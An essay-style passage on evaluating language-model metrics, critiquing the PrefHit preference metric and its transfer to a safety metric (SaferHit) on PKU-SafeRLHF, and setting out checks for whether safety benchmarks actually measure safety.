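Twelve points are few, and they are not independent because the same six judges appear twice. With so little data, only a strong correlation would reach significance, so the result for all pairs doesn't show that overall consistency is uninformative. The texts were also educational, and none were responses from the kind of models an alignment metric has to rank. Brocai and Becker chose these texts because the study needed a reliable human rating for each one.

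Another limitation of consistency on far pairs is that an evaluator needs a human ranking, or a good substitute, to know which pairs are far apart. With a human ranking, the evaluator could instead measure the judge's ranking accuracy directly. Without a ranking, a team could construct pairs with an obvious difference, for instance by removing essential steps from a good answer. A judge that is unreliable even on these pairs is a poor choice. Passing this test is weaker evidence for a judge that has to separate two similar versions of a model, because more of those pairs will be close.

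### PrefHit's claims of agreement

Yang and colleagues report a 0.98 correlation with human labels only for the similarity function, and it tests even that function indirectly. PrefHit@1 depends only on which forum answer the function ranks as most similar. All five answers address the same question, so their similarities may be close, and a function that separates related texts from unrelated ones very well can still pick the wrong answer. A better check would be how often people and llm2vec choose the same answer.

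Yang and colleagues also report that their metrics agree strongly with BLEU, ROUGE and reward models. They write that most of the Spearman correlations are above 0.6 and that two different reward models give almost identical results. The correlations come from versions of SeAdpra with different hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. The appendix gives the scores of six versions for each of three settings.

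Correlating the metrics across versions of SeAdpra tests whether they respond alike when someone adjusts one training method on one base model. A high correlation doesn't establish that the metrics rank different models alike, which someone comparing models needs to know.

The printed scores don't support strong agreement for PrefHit@1 even among these versions. The Spearman correlations below are calculated from those scores and are not figures that Yang and colleagues report:

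| Setting varied | PrefHit@1 and first reward model | PrefHit@1 and second reward model | The two reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the training objective | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Learning rate | 0.26 | 0.09 | -0.77 |
| Batch size | -0.83 | 0.54 | -0.71 |

With six versions, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these correlations are all uncertain. But the two reward models clearly don't give almost identical results. When the batch size (the number of examples per training step) rises from 4 to 128, the first reward model's score roughly doubles, from 0.230 to 0.474, while the second's falls from 0.823 to 0.746 and PrefHit@1 falls from 0.366 to 0.243. A team that relied on the first reward model would choose the version that scores lower on the other two metrics.

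A single poor version can also produce a high correlation. Across six versions trained with different values of the weight in the training objective, the Pearson correlation between PrefHit@1 and the second reward model is 0.75. One version has the lowest score on both metrics. Without it, the correlation is -0.27, so the two sets of scores show no agreement about the other five.

The printed BLEU and ROUGE scores are too unreliable for recalculating the correlations. One version of SeAdpra appears in two tables with the same PrefHit, PrefRecall and reward scores, but its BLEU is 0.141 and its ROUGE 0.208 in one table, and the two values are swapped in the other.

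### Agreement across the 16 systems

The main StaCoCoQA table offers a better test because it covers 16 systems, eight of them general models and eight versions of Llama2-7B. Its reward column appears to come from the first reward model, since SeAdpra's score matches. Yang and colleagues give no correlations for this table. Calculated from its figures, they are:

| Metrics | Spearman correlation, 16 systems |
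|---|---|
| PrefHit and reward | 0.49 |
| PrefHit and BLEU | 0.36 |
| PrefHit and PrefRecall | 0.25 |
| PrefRecall and reward | -0.24 |

The agreement between PrefHit and reward is moderate at best. With 16 systems, the correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. The correlation also depends heavily on which systems one includes. It is 0.81 among the eight versions of Llama2-7B but only 0.36 among the eight general models. Much of the disagreement among the general models is due to Pythia-2.8B, which ranks second of all 16 systems by PrefHit and eleventh by reward. Without it, the correlation for the other seven is 0.64.

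The two correlations that involve PrefRecall are less informative because its column may mix values of $k$. The scores of all 16 systems strengthen that earlier suspicion, since nine are between 0.55 and 0.67 and the other seven are between 0.80 and 0.83. The correlation between PrefRecall and reward is 0.07 within the lower group and 0.77 within the upper one, so the negative correlation across all 16 may be an artefact of this mixing.

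Yang and colleagues found that PrefHit and reward sometimes diverge. They conclude that reward models don't always learn human preferences accurately and can't fully replace human evaluation, and they advise against relying on a single public reward model. The advice is sound, and the disagreement between their own two reward models supports it. But PrefHit isn't human evaluation either, so PrefHit's errors could equally explain the divergence.

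The paper's appendix treats agreement with reward models as evidence that PrefHit works, but its main text treats disagreement as evidence that reward models are flawed. The comparison doesn't test PrefHit if both outcomes count in its favour.

### Why correlation can't show which metric is right

A correlation is symmetrical. PrefHit correlates with reward exactly as much as reward correlates with PrefHit, so the number can't show which of them is closer to human preference. Suppose the two metrics' errors are unrelated. Then the correlation between metrics $X$ and $Y$ is the product of their correlations with the target property $T$:

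$$r_{XY} = r_{XT}\, r_{YT}$$

A correlation of 0.49 between PrefHit and the reward model could arise if both have a correlation of 0.7 with human preference, or if one has a correlation of 0.98 and the other 0.5. Shared errors, such as giving higher scores to answers that look like popular forum posts, could also produce it on their own.

Knowing that one of the metrics is good helps less than one might expect. In general, without any assumption about the errors, $r_{XT}$ can lie anywhere in the range

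$$r_{XY}\,r_{YT} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{XY}^2)(1-r_{YT}^2)}$$

Suppose the reward model's ranking of the 16 systems had a correlation of 0.8 with a human ranking. PrefHit and reward have a correlation of 0.49, so PrefHit's correlation with the human ranking could be anywhere from -0.13 to 0.92. Even if PrefHit and reward had a correlation of 0.9, the range would be 0.46 to 0.98.

To find out which metric is closer to human preference, an evaluator would have to ask people to score the models' responses. If the 16 systems each answer 276 questions once, this would take 4,416 human judgments, preferably from programmers who can tell whether the code works. The evaluator could then compare the rankings from PrefHit and the reward model with the human ranking.

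## How a preference metric was carried over to safety

Yang and colleagues also use PrefHit's rule to measure safety, as their example of transferability. They replace the gold ranking of forum answers with labels that mark the safer of two responses, and call the result SaferHit. Their argument has three steps:

1. To compute PrefHit, one needs only some existing responses to each prompt and a ranking of them on some attribute.
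2. Safety datasets contain such rankings. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a label marks the safer of two responses to the same prompt.
3. Putting that label in place of the preference ranking therefore gives a safety metric.

The formula can be applied to any ranking, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains one. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a model is safe if its responses resemble those ranked safer. Yang and colleagues' experiment provides very little evidence for this assumption.

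### The formula

SaferHit is the share of prompts on which the model's response is more similar to the safer response than to the other one:

$$\text{SaferHit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(x_i, R^i) = s_i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's response to prompt $i$, $R^i$ is the pair of existing responses, $\Phi$ returns whichever of the two is more similar to $x_i$, and $s_i$ is the response in $R^i$ with the "safer" label.

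The same replacement turns PrefRecall into SaferRecall, but SaferRecall adds no information when there are two candidate responses. For $k = 1$, both metrics check whether the most similar response is the safer one, so they give the same score. For $k = 2$, the top two include both responses, so every model scores 1 on both metrics.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) describes how the dataset was built and includes a pair that suits this method well. In the prompt, someone whose company faces a government lawsuit wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to pay through an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer, and the labels mark it as both safer and more helpful. If a model's answer recommends a lawyer, it will probably be closer to the second response and count as a hit.

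The rule can fail even here. A model might write that paying an official through an intermediary is still bribery and that investigators can trace the money. This response is safe, but it shares much of its content with the harmful one and could easily be scored as a miss.

### The test on three versions of Llama2-7B

Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B in three ways and computed SaferHit for each version on 2,848 test items. They also ran a toxicity classifier, on which lower scores are better. They did this once with responses of up to 64 tokens and once with up to 32:

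| Version | SaferHit, 64 tokens | Toxicity, 64 tokens | SaferHit, 32 tokens | Toxicity, 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.550 | 0.192 | 0.522 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.542 | 0.006 | 0.540 | 0.006 |
| Third | 0.551 | 0.006 | 0.544 | 0.005 |

With two candidates, chance is 0.5, and with this many items each score has a standard error of about 0.009. All six scores are above chance by more than sampling error would usually produce, so the models' responses resemble the safer ones slightly more often than the less safe ones.

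At 64 tokens, toxicity is about thirty times lower in the second and third versions than in the first, yet the SaferHit score barely changes. The first version even scores higher than the second. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 26 hits out of 2,848, which is well within sampling error.

The sample is large enough to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the change in SaferHit between the first and third versions runs from about 2.5 points worse to 2.7 points better. If SaferHit responded strongly to what the classifier measures, a thirtyfold drop in that measure should have changed SaferHit by more than this.

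The 32-token results look better for SaferHit, which ranks the three versions in the same order as the classifier does. The 2.2-point gap between the first and third versions isn't significant if one treats their scores as independent. It might be significant in a paired analysis, where the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors under the rule of thumb from Wang's study of evaluation noise. That passes the usual 5% threshold but narrowly misses the stricter one needed for comparing three versions.

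Yang and colleagues claim that SaferHit correlates with toxicity. The Pearson correlation calculated from the table is -0.99 at 32 tokens, as hoped, but +0.41 at 64 tokens, which is the wrong direction. Neither is significant, because with only three systems a correlation must reach 0.997 to be significant. Matching the order of three systems is also weak evidence, since a random order would match one time in six.

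The first version's toxicity is nearly eight times as high at 64 tokens as at 32, but its SaferHit is also higher, at 0.550 against 0.522. Someone who relied on SaferHit alone would conclude that the longer responses were safer. This is probably because a longer text gives the embedding more information, so the comparison picks up more of the differences between the two candidates. If so, scores at different lengths aren't comparable, and a team that raised its length limit between two versions of a model could mistake the effect of length for an improvement in safety.

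Both limits are also very short for a safety test. Thirty-two tokens is about 25 words, while Ji and colleagues let their models write up to 512 tokens. A response can open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions, which a test that stops after one or two sentences would miss.

SaferHit should be easier to apply to Ji and colleagues' pairs than to most others. For each first response, they generated ten candidates for the second, used embeddings to find the three least similar to the first, and picked one of those three that wasn't garbled. The two responses in a pair therefore tend to be very different, which should make it clearer which one a new text resembles. SaferHit's scores on these pairs were still only about 0.55, so it may not work well on datasets where the two responses are more alike.

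### A low toxicity score is weak evidence too

Toxicity isn't the same as safety, so SaferHit could in principle ignore toxicity and still measure safety. Ji and colleagues tested several classifiers on their own data, and two of the best-known ones missed nearly everything:

| Classifier | Share of unsafe responses caught | Share of safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% |
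| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% |
| Ji and colleagues' own classifier | 94% | 7.7% |

Perspective screens for abusive language, so it can miss a polite explanation of how to bribe an official. Llama Guard and its successor, both from Meta, also screen for help with crimes and other dangerous activities. Ji and colleagues' classifier has an advantage in this comparison because they trained it on the same dataset.

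If the classifier that Yang and colleagues used has the same weakness as Perspective, a toxicity of 0.006 doesn't show that the second and third versions are safe. The 64-token results therefore don't prove that SaferHit fails to measure safety. But Yang and colleagues' evidence for SaferHit was its agreement with toxicity, and without that agreement the experiment gives no reason to think that a higher SaferHit means a safer model.

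### When both labels agree, the two metrics are the same

Most prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are meant to provoke harmful responses. Language models wrote nearly 78% of them, following instructions to write questions that break a safety guideline. For the SaferHit test, however, Yang and colleagues chose benign entries whose preference and safety labels agree.

This choice nearly defeats the purpose of the test. If the preferred response is also the safer one on every item, PrefHit@1 and SaferHit count the same hits, so the two scores are equal for any model. A result on such data can't show that the metric transfers from preference to safety, because replacing the preference labels with safety labels doesn't change the calculation.

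A safety metric has to differ from a preference metric when helpfulness and safety conflict. Ji and colleagues warn annotators that this often happens with dangerous requests. They give the example of a question about how to make a bomb, where a more accurate and complete answer is less safe but better on every other criterion. Selecting entries where the labels agree removes such cases from the test.

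The entry that Yang and colleagues reprint, about watching the NBA playoffs for free, doesn't fit their description, because its two labels favour different responses. Perhaps the selection was looser than described, or perhaps the entry only illustrates the dataset's format. If the test included many such entries, SaferHit and PrefHit could differ after all, but the differences would come from pairs like this one, where both responses are labelled safe and it's hard to see what "safer" means.

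The label exists because Ji and colleagues' rules require it. Annotators first decide whether each response is safe or unsafe, and then say which of the two is safer. They must choose even when both responses have the same level of harm, unless the content is almost the same. The rule is sensible for collecting training data about harmful responses, because it extracts some information from every pair, but it can force annotators to invent a difference between two harmless responses.

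Labels of this kind are probably noisy. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers, quality controllers, project managers, researchers and GPT-4 agreed with each other between 82% and 88% of the time, but they don't give separate figures for pairs of harmless responses, where one would expect less agreement. The effect on SaferHit is easy to calculate. If a model's responses resemble the truly safer response with probability $h$, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the expected score is

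$$h(1-e) + (1-h)e$$

A model that always resembles the truly safer response would score 0.85 if 15% of the labels were wrong, and 0.60 if 40% were. A score of 0.55 could come from a model that resembles the safer response 55% of the time with perfect labels, or 75% of the time when 40% of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels may therefore partly explain SaferHit's low scores. Yang and colleagues could check this by having a few people relabel a hundred of the test pairs and measuring how often they pick the same response.

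### The safer of two harmful responses

The opposite problem arises on the rest of PKU-SafeRLHF. In one entry that Ji and colleagues print, someone asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails, and both are labelled at the most severe of three harm levels. One is still labelled "safer", so a model that imitated it would score a hit while helping with a serious crime.

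*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models with safety data, suggests that such pairs are common. It used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and in 82.2% of them the response marked as safer was classified as unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe one marked as safer. The paper discarded the rest before training.

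From these shares, we can work out how SaferHit would score two extreme models on those pairs. Based on the printed figures, both responses are unsafe in about 82% of pairs and both are safe in about 2%.

| Model | SaferHit | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the response marked as safer | 1.00 | 82% |
| Refuses every request | about 0.58 | 0% |

The second model's score is based on the assumption that a refusal resembles the safe response when exactly one of the two responses in a pair is safe, and is otherwise equally likely to resemble either. The model then gets a hit on the 16% of pairs with exactly one safe response and on half of the remaining 84%. SaferHit would therefore rank a model that gives harmful help on four out of five prompts far above one that never does.

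The 82.2% shouldn't be taken as the rate for the whole dataset. The classifier error rates that Ji and colleagues report imply that only about half of the responses in their test were unsafe by the dataset's own labels, and the share is probably lower among the safer responses. GPT-4o-mini may have applied a stricter standard, or the 43,452 pairs may be unusually harmful. Even if only 30% of the safer responses were unsafe, a model that copied them would have a perfect SaferHit and still be unacceptable.

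The safety standard can also change. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying written safety policies to model outputs, found that some PKU-SafeRLHF safety labels flip under rules based on those of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Most were borderline cases, where a response stated facts neutrally but someone could use them to do harm. The paper attributes the flips to systematic differences between the two sets of rules rather than careless labelling. A company with a strict fraud policy, for example, couldn't assume that a response the dataset marks as safe would pass its own review.

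Relative labels may remain valid more often than absolute ones when the rules change. A stricter policy can make two safe responses unsafe without changing which is worse. This is an advantage if one only wants to rank responses.

### How Ji and colleagues add an absolute standard

PKU-SafeRLHF has a safe or unsafe label for each response as well as the comparison between the two, and SaferHit ignores the former. Ji and colleagues use both kinds of label to train what they call a cost model, which gives each response a number for how harmful it is. As their text describes it, training minimizes

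$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_s)\big) + \log\sigma\big(t_h\,C(y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(t_s\,C(y_s)\big)\big]$$

where $C$ is the cost, $y_h$ is the more harmful response, $y_s$ is the safer one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The values $t_h$ and $t_s$ are +1 if the label for that response is "unsafe" and -1 if it is "safe". (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the first term, presumably by mistake, since the text says that the other two were added to a pairwise comparison.)

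The first term only trains the model to give the more harmful response a higher cost, so on its own it would leave the scale without a fixed zero, as with Bradley-Terry strengths. The other two terms fix zero as the boundary by pushing unsafe responses above it and safe ones below it. In the database example, both responses should get positive costs, and the one marked as safer should get the lower cost.

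Ji and colleagues then checked the boundary by asking people to grade the safety of responses. Grades of 3 or lower counted as unsafe, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. They also compared the cost model's ordering of responses with human preferences, using responses from several models, including some unlike those in the training data. They describe the agreement as high but illustrate it mainly with graphs. To use the cost model for a release decision, a team would need to know how many unsafe responses get a cost below zero. Even so, Ji and colleagues compared the scores with people's judgments of how safe the responses are, a check that SaferHit lacks.

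The cost model's input also includes the response it scores, so it can detect a dangerous instruction even when that response resembles neither of the two older ones.

### What Yang and colleagues did establish

The procedure transfers in the sense that it runs on new labels without changing the formula. It also costs very little. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators, assisted by GPT-4, but they have published the labels, so anyone who computes SaferHit pays only for generating responses and comparing embeddings. By their own definition of transferability, Yang and colleagues arguably met part of their goal.

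They also deserve some credit for not proposing SaferHit as the only measure of safety and for reporting the classifier's toxicity scores next to it. Without those scores, readers couldn't have seen that the two measures disagree at 64 tokens. Many papers that introduce a metric give readers less to check it with.

But being able to apply the formula to safety labels shows very little, because nothing in the formula depends on what the labels mean. One could use the same rule to compute a "LongerHit" by labeling the longer response in each pair, or assign the labels by tossing a coin. The coin-toss version would score about 0.50 for every model, only four to five points below what SaferHit gave all three versions at 64 tokens.

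Label names can also be misleading. Anthropic's human preference dataset HH-RLHF labels one response to each prompt "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the "HH" in its name stands for "helpful and harmless". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 of these pairs and found that 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. They were often rejected for being less helpful, and in one example the rejected response is a refusal. A SaferHit score computed from these labels would look like any other, but on pairs like that one it would reward a model for complying with a request it should refuse.

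For a better test, Yang and colleagues could select the PKU-SafeRLHF entries where one response is safe and the other is unsafe but labelled "more helpful". On those entries every hit for SaferHit is a miss for PrefHit, so the two scores add up to 1 and a model can't do well on both. They would also need perhaps ten models that differ widely in safety, and people to mark a sample of each model's full-length responses as safe or unsafe. If the models with fewer unsafe responses had higher SaferHit scores on the selected entries, that would be evidence that SaferHit can rank models by safety.

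## Testing whether a safety metric measures safety

SaferHit showed that a preference metric can be computed on safety labels without measuring safety, so a claim that a metric transfers needs separate evidence. Metrics do sometimes transfer between properties. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys models that grade the steps a language model writes before its final answer. A step is grounded if it fits the facts in the question, valid if it follows from earlier steps without error, coherent if it doesn't rely on something the earlier steps left out, and useful if it helps to reach the right answer.

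Lee and Hockenmaier used published results to compare how well the same evaluators judged different criteria. Evaluators that were good at judging validity were usually good at judging coherence too. Accuracy on validity correlated weakly with accuracy on groundedness, and one type of evaluator was accurate on groundedness but more than ten percentage points behind the others on validity.

Validity and usefulness fell in between. Their correlation was about 0.83, yet evaluators trained on usefulness were clearly worse at judging validity than evaluators trained to judge it on the same base model. One reason is that a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. So a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a metric for one property is good enough for the other. The agreement on validity and coherence may also partly reflect general ability, since a stronger language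 model tends to judge both better.

Someone who claims that a preference metric also measures safety should put it through five checks:

| Check | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Name the target property | The test prompts cover a different behaviour or setting from the one in the claim |
| Check the labels and the scoring rule | People who relabel a sample often disagree with the gold labels, or a model with no judgment scores well |
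| Test models known to differ in safety | The metric often fails to put the safer model ahead |
| Compare with independent safety measures | Across many models, the scores don't agree with measures that people have validated |
| Rule out preference and capability | The agreement disappears once capability is held constant, or the metric follows preference where preference and safety conflict |

### Naming the property

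A "safe" model may be one that refuses dangerous requests, one that withstands attacks or one that stays within its authority as an agent. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains that researchers need to choose a clear definition for a particular purpose before they can validate a measure, because abstract properties can't be measured directly as length can. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

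Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response. A high score on a single-exchange benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be safe when it talks with someone for an hour or works through a long task as an agent.

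Researchers usually count a model as safe when it refuses harmful questions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move towards also including helpfulness, for example by giving a model credit for explaining why it can't do what the user wants. A model that only says "no" would get full marks under the older definition but not the newer one.

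The definition also has to state how many attempts an attacker gets, because resisting one attempt is a different property from resisting many. *EvalSafetyGap* says a safety test has to specify this number, along with the attacker's access to the model and the rule for scoring partial compliance. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the model withstands 99% of single attempts, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

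A refusal rate doesn't measure how often users receive harmful responses, either. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
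| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column is recalculated from the other two because the printed results for violence and sexual content don't match the formula. Refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the number of unrefused requests differs by a factor of about 800. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and they leave out how much harm each response could do. They still show that claims about refusal and claims about exposure to harm need different evidence.

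### Whether refusal is a single property

A metric with a precise name can still measure several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests whether a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests is one property that a single score can measure. It uses results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure refusal, but on three of them almost every model passed almost every item, and the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%.

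That left HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%. The researchers analysed 398 of its items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

To test whether the items measure a single property, the researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. Some used one underlying ability to explain which items a language model passes, while another used separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items. The best single-ability model gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72%, and the three-ability model gave them 77% (geometric means, converted from the paper's measure of prediction error). The three-ability model did better in all five random splits of the data.

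Abilities on direct and contextual items correlated at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. According to the paper, this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and much less on whether it classifies a request as harmful.

The researchers also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, two models with the same overall tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company made them. On 13 items, the likelihood differed by company. When the researchers matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one item still showed a difference. Much of the apparent difference between the companies could therefore come from averaging different behaviours, although separate matching can also hide real differences.

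The researchers conclude that HarmBench's overall score, as HELM calculates it, doesn't isolate a single refusal property. This result covers these 81 models and HELM's scoring, which the researchers converted to pass or fail by requiring full marks from two language-model judges.

The copyright items seem to cause most of the practical problem. Without them, a model with a single ability assigned the outcomes an average probability of about 75%, and using separate abilities for direct and contextual items raised it to 76%. The gain was small but appeared in every split, so the distinction is probably real. A team could reasonably use one score for direct and contextual requests and report copyright separately.

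### Checking the labels and the scoring rule

Having people relabel a sample shows how often the gold labels are wrong. The scoring rule can be checked by calculating what a model with no judgment would score.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a benchmark where a model reads records of what AI agents did and marks each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records marked unsafe that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A model that marks everything unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, $\pi$. Its score is therefore

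$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.012 higher than this strategy. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, avoids the problem because labelling every record unsafe scores only 0.5.

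For a metric based on refusals, the equivalent baseline is a model that refuses everything. For a toxicity score, it is a model that always returns an empty response. If either baseline scores well, a high score on that metric doesn't show that a model is both safe and usable.

A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks to carry out as agents, and Wang and colleagues' safety score for it is one minus the average share of each task that the model completes. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, has the highest safety score of the 18 models in their main comparison, at 0.89. Someone would have to read its responses to tell whether it refused the tasks or couldn't do them.

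### Models known to differ in safety

The easiest way to get models that differ in safety is to take one model before and after safety training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, though their aim was to find the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour. They took three base models and trained each on ordinary conversations, then on human preferences for harmless responses. A separate cost model then scored the models' responses to four sets of harmful prompts.

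The safety training lowered the average cost in all 12 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on the BeaverTails prompts, it fell from -2.4 to -11.8, where lower means safer. The earlier training on ordinary conversations lowered the cost in ten comparisons and raised it in two. Nobody had established that training on ordinary conversations makes a model safer, so the two increases aren't evidence against the cost model.

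Comparing two versions of one model keeps general ability roughly constant, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a difference in score. A metric unrelated to safety would give the safer version the better score about half the time. With five pairs built on different base models, it would rank all five pairs correctly only about one time in 32.

A metric must pass this check, but passing doesn't prove much, because a program that counts the word "sorry" might well pass too. The team should therefore also test the metric on a model trained to refuse almost everything and on one that refuses in unusual wording. If the first model gets the best safety score, the metric is measuring refusal, and if the second is scored as unsafe, the metric is measuring a style of refusal.

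### Agreement with other safety measures

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same property. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the harmlessness of each response, up to 10, and compared the ratings with the cost scores. The correlation was -0.77, negative because a lower cost means a safer response. For example, a list of pranks to play on a senile person had a cost of 23.4 and a rating of 1, while a refusal to help steal an ambulance had a cost of -19.6 and a rating of 10.

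This is fairly good evidence that the two judges respond to the same thing, since one is a model trained to score harm and the other is a general model following written instructions. But a correlation of 0.77 means they share only about 59% of their variation, and obvious cases like these two account for much of that. All the responses also came from one model, a version of Llama2-7B, so the result shows agreement about which responses are harmful but doesn't test whether the judges agree about which models are safer, as a team choosing between models would need.

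Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks rank models similarly on a much larger scale, running 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They used the benchmarks' own descriptions to sort them into four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on answer format. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

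Capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently correlated with each other, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were frequently close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks meant to measure refusal can therefore rank the same models in nearly unrelated orders.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the individual test items. They tested whether a separate hidden ability for each of two benchmarks predicted models' results better than a single ability for both. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Neither gain is large, but the gain for safety benchmarks is nearly three times as large as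 the other.

Some of the agreement that did appear may come from how benchmarks are scored. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format (regression coefficient 0.28) predicted agreement better than sharing a concept (0.14). Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge mostly grouped together, separate from the rest. If a new safety metric uses such a judge, agreement with another judge-based metric is weak evidence that it measures safety, and agreement with a measure that works differently is more convincing.

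Desai and colleagues point out that psychologists usually gather convergent evidence by comparing a new test with validated ones, but few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated that way. A low correlation between two safety benchmarks could mean that either is flawed, or that they define the concept in different but reasonable ways. The researchers therefore compare a benchmark with a group of others that claim to measure the same thing, and they don't treat low agreement as proof of poor design.

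Comparing a new metric with a group of benchmarks reduces the influence of any one bad benchmark, but it doesn't help if most of them share a flaw. Before making the comparison, a team should check how well the benchmarks agree with each other. If their correlations are near zero, agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the new metric measures safety. The team would then do better to have people label a sample of each model's responses and compare the metric with those labels.

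The number of models also matters a lot. With results for seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of -0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised as harmless. This suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what one would expect by chance.

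A team needs about 20 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, and about 47 to detect one of 0.4. Models from one developer often resemble each other, so in practice the team needs more.

The strongest agreement in Wang and colleagues' study was between AgentHarm and a test built on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden prompts. The researchers presented each prompt in three "jailbreak" formats designed to get around a model's safety training. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. When they resampled by developer, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

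Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues treat the result as convergent evidence for that property but not for safety in general. Resistance to prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions, seems to be a different property. The correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, is -0.24 when calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores for 18 models.

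### Refusals in preference data

Discriminant evidence shows that a metric doesn't simply measure something other than safety. If the metric was carried over from preference data, the most obvious thing it might measure instead is preference.

People who ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions usually want them, so they may well vote for a response that provides them over a refusal. Annotators who follow a safety policy would prefer the refusal, so the same pair of responses can get opposite labels depending on who judges it and what guidelines they follow. In HH-RLHF, for example, the "rejected" response is often a safe one that annotators found less helpful.

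*EvalSafetyGap* notes that model judges can favour headings, bullet points and other signs of structure even when the content is the same. Refusals often have a different format from full answers, so a judge may mark them up or down for reasons unrelated to safety. A team can measure this by writing the same refusal in several formats and lengths and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

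Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary conversations, which limits how much we can learn about safety from a general preference metric. Suppose two models are equally good except that A refuses every request about violence and extremism while B answers them. Yu and colleagues put these at 0.79% of requests. A's win rate against B would fall from 50% to 49.6% if voters always preferred B's answers to those requests, or rise to 50.4% if they always preferred A's refusals. Detecting either change would take more than 100,000 comparisons.

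Sexual content makes up about 6% of requests, so the same calculation gives a loss or gain of three points. That is enough to affect a close ranking, but someone who sees only the overall win rate can't tell whether a three-point loss comes from refusals or from worse answers.

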